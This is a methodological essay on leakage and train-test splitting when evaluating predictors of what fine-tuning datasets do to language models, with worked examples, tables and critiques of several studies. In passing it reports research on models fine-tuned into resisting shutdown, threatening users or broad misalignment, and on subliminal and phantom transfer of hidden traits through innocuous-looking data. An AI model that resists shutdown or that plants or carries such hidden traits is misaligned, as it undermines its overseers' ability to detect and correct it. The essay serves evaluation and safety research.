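The coefficient α sets the strength of the push. The researchers published forecasts at several values for Qwen3-14B. The table gives the Reagan forecasts computed from 32 examples, and the forecast rate of unsafe answers for two sets of harmless instructions:

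| α | Mentions Reagan (%) | Unsafe answers, data with safety topics (%) | Unsafe answers, data without safety topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.6 | 48.0 | 40.35 |
| −1 | 4.4 | 46.0 | 41.0 |
| 0 (original model) | 9.4 | 40.75 | 40.75 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 43.25 | 46.9 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 47.25 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| *Outcome after fine-tuning* | *98.4* | *41.85* | *44.85* |

The Reagan forecast more than doubles between α = 0 and α = 2, then collapses at 3, where the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense. For the data with safety topics, subtracting the vector raises the unsafe rate about as much as adding it. So at least in that column, we can infer little from the rise about which way the data would push the model.

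The researchers describe their choice of α in two ways. In the main text, they write that they "select the best result as our prediction" from coefficients between 0 and 8, without defining "best". In an appendix, they write that they take the "maximum viable value", the point where the model is still coherent and shows the trait most strongly. The forecasts would be circular if "best" meant closest to the outcome, but not if it meant the strongest coherent effect, which can be found without knowing the outcome.

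The published numbers fit the second reading better. Both reported safety forecasts match α = 2, although α = 1 would have been closer to the outcome each time. For New York City, the original model's rate would have been closer than the reported forecast. I would therefore not call this result circular, but the description doesn't specify how the coefficients were spaced, how coherence was tested, or whether each dataset got its own coefficient.

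The reported forecasts for Qwen3-14B are a mixed bag:

| Target | Original rate (%) | Forecast (%) | Rate after fine-tuning (%) | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | −72.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |

The panda forecast is close, but the method forecasts almost the same rise for Reagan, where the actual rise was five times as large, and it gets the direction wrong for New York City. The researchers call the New York City result an anomaly and note that fine-tuning on neutral data lowered the rate too, to 0.8%. Their conclusion that the method "reliably captures the direction and magnitude" of these changes is too strong.

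Picking the strongest effect also biases the forecast upward. The range of coefficients includes 0, which leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate in the range can't be below the original rate. A method that always picks the highest rate therefore couldn't have forecast the fall for New York City.

The second setting that could leak outcomes is a threshold. If a forecast differs from the original rate by less than this threshold, the researchers count it as unsuccessful and record it as 0. All four forecasts for neutral data in their main comparison are 0, so how well the method separates biased data from neutral data depends on the threshold. The threshold varies by model and task, and the researchers don't explain how they set it. If they set it after seeing which datasets had changed the models, that would be leakage. A user with a new dataset needs fixed rules for both α and the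 threshold before fine-tuning anything.

### Leakage in two-stage predictors

Some predictors turn past outcomes into a feature, such as an average or a direction, and then fit a regression on that feature. Outcomes can still leak in even if the builder leaves each run out of its own feature.

Suppose we predict each of the four outcomes in the first section's invented table from a single feature, the average outcome of the other three runs. This feature contains no information about the run itself, so it shouldn't be able to predict the run's outcome.

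| Run | Outcome | Average of the other three runs | Average of the other runs, excluding run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 17.7 | 11.5 |
| 3 (held out) | 30 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 19.3 | 14.0 |

Now hold out run 3 and fit a line to runs 1, 2 and 4, using the third column as the feature. The three points lie exactly on the line

outcome = 61 − 3 × feature.

Run 3's feature is 10.3, so the forecast is 30, which exactly matches its outcome. The features of the three training runs include run 3's outcome, even though its own feature doesn't. The 61 in the formula is the sum of all four outcomes, so the regression recovers run 3's outcome by subtracting the other three.

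Recomputing the training features without run 3 fixes this, as the last column shows. The line becomes outcome = 31 − 2 × feature, and the forecast for run 3 is 10.3. This is the average of the other three outcomes, which is the best one can expect from a feature that carries no information about the outcome.

Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, found this kind of leakage in a real pipeline. They classified what families and surgeons said in 21 recorded consultations with 19 patients. A language model labelled each passage using a prompt with four labelled examples, none from the same patient. The researchers saved the model's labels and used them as inputs to a second model, which they tested on one held-out patient at a time, giving 19 outer folds. In three folds, the prompts used to label the training patients' passages had included examples from the held-out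 patient.

The saved labels were fine for testing the language model by itself, but not for training the second model. Modenesi and colleagues didn't estimate how much this leakage inflated the scores, because it interacted with leakage from patients who had two recordings. They left the affected results out of their main findings and recommend generating every labelled example and saved output inside the outer fold that uses it.

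The equivalents in a predictor of fine-tuning outcomes are saved directions, saved averages of past outcomes, and past datasets used as worked examples in a prompt. With 24 datasets, the builder needs a direction for each of the 276 pairs of datasets that can be left out, which is slow if each direction requires a new search for features.

Chen and colleagues' regression also has two stages, because it uses the failure mode's frequency in past runs. They compute that frequency from training runs only, so it doesn't leak any test outcomes.

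Two-stage leakage isn't always serious, either. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) expected it to inflate scores when he combined several models' held-out predictions in a second model, but he found a slightly negative effect. His datasets typically had about 1,900 rows, so one row's outcome had little influence on the other rows' features. The invented example is the opposite extreme, with four rows and a feature that consists entirely of outcomes. A dataset of a few dozen runs falls between the two, so recomputing the features is safer.

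### Outcome measures built from a source model

Leakage can also enter through the evaluation. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. One of their misalignment measures uses 69 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. They calculated how far each fine-tuning run shifted the model's relative preference for the misaligned answer.

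The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, and the researchers then selected pairs by reviewing their alignment, coherence and meaning. They therefore measured all three models using answers from only one. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the answers may favour the medical model's way of responding.

There is no clear sign of favouritism in their results, although the measure does behave differently from the models' own answers:

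| Measure | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in preference, 50 pairs used to find directions | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Shift in preference, 10 validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned answers when generating freely | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

The financial model, not the medical one, has the largest shift in both sets. On the validation pairs, the three models' shifts are almost identical, although their rates of misaligned answers differ by nearly eight percentage points. With only ten pairs, this might be noise.

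The risk is greater if someone uses such a measure as the outcome for a predictor. Suppose the predictor contains a direction from the medical model, and the outcome is a preference for answers that the medical model wrote. A candidate dataset with similar wording could raise both the forecast and the outcome, even if it didn't make the model any more misaligned in general. The two would agree because both depend on the medical model. The usual precautions with splits wouldn't catch this, because the evaluation uses the medical model's answers.

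Choosing questions because one source model answers them badly causes a related problem. Some of those bad answers will be due to chance, so the selected questions will overstate how misaligned that model is compared with a new one. A builder can avoid both problems by writing the questions before training any source model, or by choosing them with a model that plays no other part in the study. Haseeb and Tahir used the answer pairs to choose five attention heads, but reduced their reliance on the pairs by testing their main claim on freely generated answers. Replacing those heads' outputs with the original model's cut the financial model's misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%.

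### Language models that have read the result

When a language model makes the forecast, its training data may already include the outcome. The insecure-code result has been public since 2025, so a model trained on later text could forecast misalignment for that dataset without using any of its examples.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) examines the same problem in forecasts of world events. Using only outcomes from after a model's stated training cutoff may not prevent leakage, because developers don't guarantee those cutoffs. When asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 replied that it didn't know. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this might have been a guess, since the press had discussed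 a November visit in October. The model's release date is a safer bound, as long as nobody later adds information through the system prompt or a search tool.

Search tools can also leak outcomes. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and still got pages about US politics, although the date became linked with politics mostly after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some of the pages were misdated, and the restriction didn't apply to the ranking system, which had learned from later events. A forecaster that can search the web shouldn't be tested on published datasets at all.

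Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. If someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the tester can only know the answer already if it is no, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another had answers that could be inferred from this sort of timing. Fine-tuning datasets probably have a similar problem. Researchers rarely publish a paper about a list of random-looking numbers unless training on it did something strange, so a forecaster could reasonably predict a strange effect just because the dataset is in the test.

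Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that leakage can't be reliably detected by the common check of comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its cutoff. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that auditors usually read as leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, and scores alone can't separate that knowledge from a memorised answer.

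They also show that a little leakage goes a long way. Suppose the forecast is a mixture of an honest forecast p and the outcome y, with weight w on the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w)p + wy.

The error is multiplied by 1 − w, so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². If the forecast without the leak is 0.4 and the answer is "yes", the Brier score is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the score falls to 0.09, so half of the leaked signal produces three quarters of the possible gain.

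Leaked outcomes raise a predictor's score most when a forecast made without them would be furthest off. This complicates tests of misalignment predictors, because the best-known datasets are famous for results that surprised researchers.

To measure the leakage, Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the tested model with a reference, such as a similar model whose training ended before any of the answers appeared. If the tested model's advantage on older questions exceeds the reference model's, the excess is an estimate of leakage. A much weaker reference may make this estimate too high, because it might not show the same legitimate benefit from recent knowledge. Asking the question in several wordings can reveal partial leakage but not its size.

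An easier test is to withhold the data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) does this for language models that read central-bank statements, by giving a model only a date and asking about an outcome it could know only from later text. For a fine-tuning dataset, a builder can supply only the name and a one-line description. If the forecast is just as accurate without the examples, they add little to it. The model might still have guessed the outcome from the name or description rather than remembered it, since "insecure code" sounds harmful, so the builder should run the same test on a model whose training data predates the result.

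Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by making their own datasets and running the fine-tuning themselves. A forecaster built before they published couldn't have been trained on those outcomes, but a later one might have been.

### How much each type inflates scores

Roth measured several types of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. On each dataset, he ran the same cross-validation with and without a deliberate error and compared the AUCs. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, did the same with five errors on eight datasets, using three kinds of model and five random splits, for 600 paired comparisons.

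| Error | Average rise in AUC, Roth | Average rise in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling with all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | not listed | −0.001 |
| Early stopping based on the test set | 0.008 | not tested |
| Selecting features with all the outcomes | 0.018 (tables with many features) | 0.019 |
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, test rows included | 0.021 | 0.024 |
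| Copying test rows into the training set | 0.013 to 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Reporting the best of ten model configurations on the test set | 0.040 | not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 | not tested |

The two studies agree well where they overlap. Errors that use the test outcomes or test rows distort the results most, while rescaling barely affects them. The figure for seeds is less certain than it looks, because a separate experiment by Roth gave only 0.016 for random forests (which average many randomised decision trees) and zero for logistic regression.

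These averages probably understate the danger with a few dozen fine-tuning runs. When Roth cut his tables to 50 rows, the rise was 0.115 from choosing the best configuration and 0.137 from choosing the best seed. He attributes about 95% of the first rise to noise. The rest is genuine improvement, because some configurations are better than others.

A category's average outcome also leaks more when the category has few rows. Sharma added meaningless categories to each dataset and varied the number of rows in each category. The leaked average raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.006 with about 50 rows per category, but by 0.059 with two, because each test row supplied a large share of its own average. In a table of fine-tuning runs, each dataset is a category, and it may well have only two or three runs.

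I would trust the reassuring result on rescaling least. Roth attributes it to the small number of features relative to rows, typically 18 features for 1,900 rows. A predictor with 5,120 activations and 24 runs has over 200 features per row, and in the earlier example, subtracting a shared average was enough to raise a meaningless AUC to 0.8. The ratio also mattered in Roth's results on feature selection, where the rise averaged 0.001 on ordinary tables but reached 0.10 on some with about as many features as rows.

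Both studies also treat the rows as independent, but fine-tuning runs share datasets, base models and recipes. Roth tested only one table with grouped rows, where ignoring the groups added about 0.01, and he warns that medical or customer data would probably show a larger effect. Neither study included language models or difference vectors. The ranking of errors is still a sensible guide to what to check first, but with 24 runs, one careless choice could easily add 0.1 to the AUC.

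## Deciding which datasets are siblings

Removing a dataset from a predictor's training data does little good if a near-copy remains there. Near-copies are common because researchers seldom write a fine-tuning dataset from scratch. They sample, rewrite, filter and relabel existing ones, and often release the results together. Datasets with a common origin are siblings, and a dataset family is a group of siblings that must stay on the same side of a split. The predictor's builder has to decide which datasets belong to each family before choosing a test.

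### What siblings have in common

| Shared origin | Example |
|---|---|
| Source text | two sets of questions and answers based on one medical textbook |
| Generating model | legal advice and cooking tips from one model with one system prompt |
| Prompt recipe | one instruction to write subtly harmful answers, applied to three subjects |
| Parent dataset | a full dataset, a 10% sample of it, and a copy with some labels scrambled |
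| Hyperparameter sweep | one dataset used at three learning rates |
| Training run | checkpoints from steps 100, 200 and 300 of one run |

Sweeps and checkpoints reuse a single dataset, so their rows belong together too. Runs of one dataset on different base models also belong together, because they often have the same outcome. Ye and colleagues used one small Qwen model to search for datasets with surprising side effects, then fine-tuned five other models on each dataset they kept. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five, so the outcome for one model was a fairly safe guess for the others.

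Text written from the same recipe can come out the same even when a person writes it. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that judges how urgently patients at Rwandan health centres need care. The author wrote the English, French and Kiswahili sentences from one list of 2,400 clinical cues, which turned out to contain 100 duplicates. When a cue appeared twice, the author wrote the same sentence about 96% of the time in each language.

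### Traits that no reader can see

Some sibling datasets don't visibly resemble each other. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model with some trait generates text that never mentions the trait, and a student model fine-tuned on that text acquires it. In their best-known example, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and the student comes to prefer owls too. They found similar effects with code and step-by-step reasoning, and one of the traits was misalignment.

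Ye and colleagues used a related method, phantom transfer, on a larger scale. They instructed a teacher model to adopt a behaviour, such as acting as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and had it answer about 52,000 everyday prompts as concisely as possible. They dropped any answer that contained a telltale keyword, had GPT-5-mini rate each remaining answer three times for any hint of the behaviour, and kept only those with an average rating of zero. They drew 2,048 datasets from these answers, and 1,634 of them still induced the behaviour by their test.

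That figure probably overstates the teacher's influence, because the researchers later found that ordinary fine-tuning data can also push some of these behaviours past the threshold. Still, a builder can't rule out that two datasets are siblings just by reading them. Two datasets from one teacher might share a trait even if one is about cooking and the other contains only numbers. The trait may come from the teacher's system prompt or earlier fine-tuning, so the builder needs a record of both as well as the model's name.

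### From records to families

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. For each dataset, record its source text, generating model, system prompt, recipe, parent, filters and creators.
2. Link every two datasets that share an origin.
3. Treat each connected group as a family.
4. Look for missing links by comparing the texts and the predictor's features.

In a connected group, you can get from any dataset to any other by following links. Suppose dataset A contains bad medical advice, B is a sample of A, C is B rewritten as computer code, and D contains good answers to A's questions. C and D may have no sentence in common, but they belong to the same family because C is linked to B, B to A, and A to D.

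If every shared origin made datasets siblings, most of the field might end up in a single family, because so many datasets come from a few popular models. Whether a shared origin should count depends on whether users' new datasets will share it too. If those datasets will also come from GPT-4o, then sharing GPT-4o gives the predictor no unfair advantage in the test. A shared system prompt or list of questions usually does give it an unfair advantage, because a new user's dataset won't have it.

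To measure text overlap, the builder counts the rows in one dataset that have a near-copy in another. Ye and colleagues did this twice, once by comparing words and once by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. They counted two rows as near-copies if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for words and 0.95 for embeddings. Embeddings can catch paraphrases that share few words.

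The last check is to train a classifier on some datasets from each family and test whether it can guess the family of the others from the features the predictor uses. If it does much better than chance, the predictor could also recognise families, so a sibling left in the training set could reveal the outcome. Such recognition can be easy, since Rane's classifier, described earlier, identified a dataset from a new sample of its examples at least 98% of the time.

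If such a classifier often mistakes members of one family for members of another, the two families may share an origin that nobody recorded. They may also just have the same effect on a model, so the builder should recheck the records before merging them.

These checks should only add links. A low similarity score is no reason to separate a dataset from its known parent.

### Zero family overlap, complete leakage

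Bayizere's first corpus shows how a family split can fail while appearing to work. A program generated a million rows by combining 184 symptom phrases with openings, times and closing lines. One test held out whole families of rows, and according to its log, training and test shared no families and no identical rows. But a phrase could belong to more than one family, and the phrase determined the urgency label. All 114,321 test rows used a phrase that also appeared in training.

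The log also showed this in a field that gave the leaked fraction as 1.0, but people looked only at the two zeros.

The same could happen to someone who groups fine-tuning datasets by subject. The "medical" and "legal" families would share no datasets, but both might contain harmful answers written from the same templates. The builder therefore has to check whether the families overlap in anything that might determine the outcome, as well as in their names.

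For the second corpus, Bayizere grouped phrases if one contained the other. This missed pairs in which a patient and a relative describe the same condition. The two Kinyarwanda sentences for fever with a rash share no opening characters, and their word overlap is 0.40, far below the project's 0.85 threshold for near-duplicates. He counted 60 of 61 such pairs in separate groups, but notes that this count can't be reproduced from the published code.

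No reasonable similarity threshold would have fixed this. He instead used the authoring records, which listed the phrases written for each condition, and merged each condition's phrases into one group. He also made the program stop if it couldn't find a phrase listed in the records. This was a sensible precaution, because earlier mismatches in capitals, spaces and full stops had silently assigned rows to the wrong phrase or to none.

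Grouping properly can leave very little to test on. One of his evaluation sets had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences.

### TuneAhead's random split

TuneAhead, Luo and colleagues' regression on past runs, has one of the largest collections of runs among the predictors discussed here. It forecasts a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its inputs are 14 dataset statistics, such as size, vocabulary and share of near-duplicates, and 10 measurements from the first 100 steps of training on that dataset.

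Luo and colleagues made the collection's more than 1,300 dataset versions from public instruction datasets, of which they name only two, Alpaca and Dolly, as examples. They took samples of 500 to 25,000 examples, selected subjects, corrupted up to 20% of the labels, and had language models write further examples based on the originals. They then split the runs at random (seed 36), with 46% for training, 28% for testing, and the rest for validation and calibration.

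Almost every test run must therefore have siblings in the training set. Even for a run with nine siblings, the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.54⁹, or 0.4%. The same dataset may also appear in both the training and test sets. The paper describes trying several learning rates and batch sizes on each dataset, but it gives "1,300+" as both the number of datasets and the number of runs, so it is unclear how many runs share a dataset.

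On this split, the results were:

| Method | RMSE (percentage points) | Forecasts within 2 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 82.5 |
| ProxyLM (scores of small models) | 2.11 | 67.9 |
| Speed at which the loss falls in the first 100 steps | 3.33 | 50.0 |
| TuneAhead, training measurements only | 3.38 | 35.8 |
| TuneAhead, dataset statistics only | 3.50 | 32.8 |
| Base model's perplexity on the dataset | 6.58 | 22.0 |
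| Extrapolation from the loss after 100 steps | 7.43 | 23.9 |

The published errors and R² values (the share of the variation that a method explains) imply that the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so an RMSE of 1.47 is a strong result within this collection. It supports the claim that TuneAhead can forecast the outcome of training the same base model on another version of a familiar source, made in a familiar way. That could help someone who is cleaning up Alpaca and wants to know which version to train on.

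It doesn't show how well TuneAhead would do on a dataset from a new source, and none of the paper's other tests does either:

- The appendix breaks the errors down by exam subject, learning rate and batch size, but not by source.
- The test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, reuses the same fine-tuned models.
- For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B, the researchers fitted new predictors to new runs on each model, so these tests also don't hold out a source.
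- The 450 summarisation runs all use versions of one dataset, SAMSum, and so form a single family.

The error would probably be higher on a new source, because average length and vocabulary could reveal which source a version came from, and the predictor could then learn the scores typical of that source. This is an inference, since nobody has published a test of it. The increase could be small if most of the variation comes from label noise and training settings that affect every source similarly.

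The paper reports a test set of 370 runs, but no number of correct predictions out of 370 rounds to 82.5%. TuneAhead's accuracies in the main MMLU results, and in the breakdowns by learning rate and batch size, fit a test set of 268 runs.

### Two types of circularity in genetics

Geneticists had a similar problem with programs that predict whether a missense variant, a change to one building block of a protein, causes disease. In 2015, Dominik Grimm and colleagues described two types of circularity in tests of these programs. In type 1, the same variant is in both the training and test sets. In type 2, the training and test sets contain different variants of the same gene, and nearly all of that gene's known variants have the same label. A program can then score well by learning which genes usually have harmful variants, without learning anything about the individual variants.

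With fine-tuning datasets, type 1 occurs when the same dataset is in both the training and test sets, perhaps under two names. Type 2 occurs when, for example, ten versions of an insecure-code dataset, all of which cause misalignment, are split between the training and test sets. Removing duplicates fixes only type 1.

One way to avoid type 2 circularity is to test on groups that contain both labels. Lin, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred*, ran seven programs on a set of genes whose variants all had the same label within each gene, and on another set whose genes had variants with both labels. They scored each program by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and about 0 for guessing. FATHMM, an older program, scored 0.327 on the single-label genes and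 much lower on the mixed genes, though the paper gives the lower score as 0.183 in one place and 0.071 in another.

Lin and colleagues' own program, VariPred, scored 0.466 on the mixed genes and −0.145 on the single-label ones, and they conclude that type 2 circularity doesn't affect it. The mixed score is encouraging, but a score below zero suggests that the two sets differ in more than how their labels are grouped. A cleaner test uses a single test set and balances the labels within each gene. When Lin and colleagues did this with another database, VariPred's score fell from 0.714 to 0.623, and the next-best program's fell from 0.673 to 0.567. Changing the mix of labels can also alter this measure, so circularity may not explain the whole drop.

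They also retrained VariPred with no closely related proteins shared between training and test. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while its AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The size of the drop won't carry over to fine-tuning, but the result shows that removing relatives can appear to hurt performance much more on one measure than on another.

A mixed-label test can reveal that a predictor distinguishes between families but not between runs within a family. In an invented example, 40 fine-tuning runs are divided into four families of ten. Nine runs in each of two families produce misalignment, as does one run in each of the other two. A predictor based only on each family's usual rate forecasts 0.9 for every run in the first two families and 0.1 for every run in the others. Its AUC is 0.90 across all 40 runs, counting ties as half, but 0.5 within each family because all the forecasts there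 are the same.

Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset forms a mixed pair with their second version of it, in which the user asks for the insecure code for a computer-security class. The model trained on the second version didn't become broadly misaligned. A predictor that reacts only to vulnerable code would give both versions the same forecast. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the same false facts in two ways, and one way nearly always caused more misalignment, so their datasets are another good source of pairs.

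A predictor might still pass by associating words such as "class" with safe datasets, so the pairs should differ in several ways. If other versions of insecure code stay in the training set, the test shows only that the predictor can distinguish versions of a familiar dataset.

### DSSE-1: 6,575 datasets, far fewer families

DSSE-1 is the collection that Ye and colleagues built to study surprising side effects. Each dataset has about 150 examples and targets one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. The researchers produced 9,119 candidates in several ways:

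| Method | How it makes a dataset | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data evolution | A language model repeatedly edits written descriptions of datasets, and another writes the examples. | 2,967 | 2,235 |
| Dataset policy gradient | A generator, trained to increase the behaviour, rewrites Stack Exchange answers. | 2,048 | 882 |
| Phantom transfer, concise answers | The researchers draw from a teacher's filtered answers. | 2,048 | 1,634 |
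| Phantom transfer, no length limit | The researchers do the same with longer answers. | 2,048 | 1,820 |
| Logit-linear selection | The researchers keep existing examples whose answers become likelier when a model is told to adopt the behaviour. | 8 | 4 |

To stay in the collection, a dataset had to raise the behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B above the top of the 95% confidence interval for the original model. A Gemma model judged this first, and Claude Opus 4.8 then rescored the same responses. At least three responses had to show the behaviour. Datasets from data evolution also had to look harmless to the Gemma judges, and the researchers kept only one of these datasets per description.

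The evolved datasets are related by descent. For each behaviour, the search started with 200 descriptions in four separate populations and ran for 40 generations, with each child made by a small edit to its parent. In preliminary runs for one behaviour, the correlation between a child's fitness and its parent's was 0.36 with small edits, compared with 0.03 when the model rewrote descriptions freely. Fitness combined the strength of the behaviour with how harmless the data looked, so the higher correlation is only indirect evidence that related datasets have similar outcomes.

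Low overlap between datasets can't show that they are unrelated, because random draws from one large pool also share few rows. Ye and colleagues describe the datasets as distinct because, for most methods, fewer than one row in 200 has a near-copy in another dataset made by the same method for the same behaviour. Two random draws of 150 answers from a pool of N share 150²/N answers on average. Across the eight pools of concise phantom-transfer answers, the expected overlap is 0.45% of rows, and the researchers measured 0.44%. These datasets also have the same teacher, system prompt and filter.

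If each generator, pool of answers and evolving population counts as a family, the collection has about 60 families, or somewhat more because the search restarted some populations. Grouping datasets by shared source prompts and generating models as well leaves only about four families, roughly one for each basic method. The grouping into about 60 is reasonable for testing whether a predictor works on a new search by the same methods, but testing whether it works on datasets made in some other way requires the grouping into about four.

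Each of the roughly 60 families also targets a single behaviour, which makes type 2 circularity possible. A predictor could learn to recognise datasets from the generator trained to produce threats and predict "threatening the user" for all of them. The rejected candidates could provide a mixed-label test, since 1,163 datasets from the trained generators failed the behaviour test and 885 passed. But some of those labels will be unreliable. When the researchers retrained on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66% passed that version's stricter test again.

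The human and model forecasts don't have the sibling problem, because neither the researchers nor the model had trained on the collection's outcomes. In the human study, 21 machine-learning researchers made 168 guesses about 64 datasets and learned the answers only afterwards. Most datasets induce several behaviours, so a guess counted as correct if it named any of them. This rule put chance at 50% in the results given at the start, where the researchers scored 63% and the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%. If only the target behaviour counts, chance falls to 12.5%, the researchers' score to 21% and the model's to 57%.

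Always answering that the model would resist shutdown would have scored at least 67%, compared with the 63% achieved, because 43 of the 64 datasets had that effect. The model also gained most of its extra credit from this answer, so the stricter scores are a better guide to how much each could tell from the data. A predictor trained on a random split of DSSE-1 could beat both by recognising sibling datasets, without being better at predicting the effect of an unfamiliar one.

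### One family of bad advice, or three?

The bad medical, financial and sports advice datasets cover different subjects, but in each one a user asks for advice and gets a plausible, harmful answer. One research team released all three in 2025. They are one family under the procedure above.

There is good reason not to define families by the similarity of the datasets' difference vectors. Models trained on harmful datasets have similar misalignment directions, so this definition could put every harmful dataset in one family. That would throw away useful evidence, because the similarity may be exactly what a predictor should learn. The definition would also miss obvious relatives. In the earlier cosines for Qwen, the medical advice was less similar to its own rewrite as code than to a dataset of aesthetic preferences.

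Grouping datasets by origin avoids both mistakes. The three advice datasets belong together because of how their creators made them, while a harmful dataset from an unrelated project stays separate even if its effect is identical. If the predictor works on that separate dataset, that is better evidence that it has learned something about misalignment rather than about how the advice datasets were made.

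Treating the advice datasets as three families is still reasonable for a narrower question, such as whether a predictor built on medical and financial advice also works on sports advice in the same format. But the hospital's discharge letters weren't written with this recipe, so the three datasets count as one family when the hospital wants a forecast for those letters.

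## Choosing what to hold out

Once the families are settled, the builder has to choose which runs to hold out for the test. The choice depends on what will be new when someone uses the predictor. A team cleaning up Alpaca will use it on another version of a dataset already in the builder's table, but the hospital will use it on letters unrelated to anything there. A test that holds out one version of a dataset and leaves the other versions in is fair for the team, but it is far too easy to show how well the predictor will work for the hospital.

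### Splits and the claims they support

| Split | What is new in the test | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | the combination of dataset version, base model and settings | forecasts for further variants of known data |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | one dataset, with its siblings still in training | forecasts for a new version of a known source |
| Family-held-out | a whole dataset family | forecasts for data of unrelated origin |
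| Base-model-held-out | a base model, or a whole base-model family | forecasts for known data on a new model |
| Both new | a dataset family and a base model | forecasts for a stranger's data on next year's model |

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed largely at medical researchers, gives the general rule of holding out whatever will be new when the model is used. If the claim concerns new people, 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units. Repeating a random split of the segments gives a steadier score, but it still measures performance on people whose recordings were also in the training data. Similarly, no number of random splits of the TuneAhead runs could show how well that predictor works on a new source. Luo and colleagues did avoid one smaller problem. They averaged each run's score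 over three random seeds, so repeats of one run can't appear in both the training and test sets.

The gap between the first and third rows can be large. Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL, an existing predictor of training curves, on a pool of past runs. They scored it by how much it reduced the error of repeating the last observed value, so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. NCPL scored 0.79 when the pool contained other runs from the test run's hyperparameter sweep, and 0.28 when it didn't. NCPL is also given the first fifth of the run it forecasts. A predictor that works before training starts has no early curve, so its score might drop even more.

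The same benchmark shows how hard it can be to remove every related run. Zhao and colleagues kept runs that resumed from or branched off one another on the same side of the split. But when they also linked runs through shared families and aliases, 462 of the 918 runs in one training pool were connected to a test run. Some of these links may be harmless. Removing the 22 linked records they found in two other pools changed the scores of a small retrained forecaster by at most 0.022.

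Leave-one-dataset-out is a reasonable test for the Alpaca team, since versions of one dataset can have quite different outcomes. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on shop reviews from Flipkart, and another on a version of the same dataset with the share of negative reviews raised from about 20% to 50%. The model trained on the original version classified 77% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 58% for the one trained on the balanced version and 51% for the model before fine-tuning. A predictor that can tell such versions apart is useful, even if it can't predict outcomes for other sources.

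Holding out only the base model is usually the weakest test of whether a predictor has learned how data affects outcomes. Ye and colleagues found that side effects often carried over between models, so a predictor could do well by copying the outcome of the same dataset on another model. Chen and colleagues found that the outcome depended more on which dataset was used than on the model or the failure mode. If the claim is about a new family of models, holding out one Qwen model isn't enough while other Qwen models stay in the predictor's training set.

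### What leaving out one dataset leaves behind

The earlier example had 24 unrelated datasets with coin-flip labels. Suppose instead that the 24 datasets form six families of four. Difference vectors from the same family have a pairwise cosine of 0.6, vectors from different families are unrelated, and one coin toss per family decides the label of all four members. The labels are still random, so the correct AUC for a new family is still 0.5.

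The builder scores dataset j with its own difference vector, as before. If v includes every dataset, j's own vector contributes 1/24 = 0.042 in the direction of its label, and its three siblings, which have the same label, contribute

3 × 0.6/24 = 0.075.

Leaving out dataset j removes the 0.042 and keeps the 0.075. So the builder has removed the smaller of the two leaks.

The noise comes from the other five families. Four vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.6 have a sum whose squared length is 4 + 12 × 0.6 = 11.2. The dot product of dataset j's vector with five such sums, in 5,120 random dimensions, is typically √(5 × 11.2/5,120) = 0.105, and dividing by 24 gives 0.0044. The siblings' contribution is 17 times as large, and the leave-one-dataset-out test separates the two labels perfectly. Leaving out all four members of the family removes both the dataset's own contribution and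 its siblings'.

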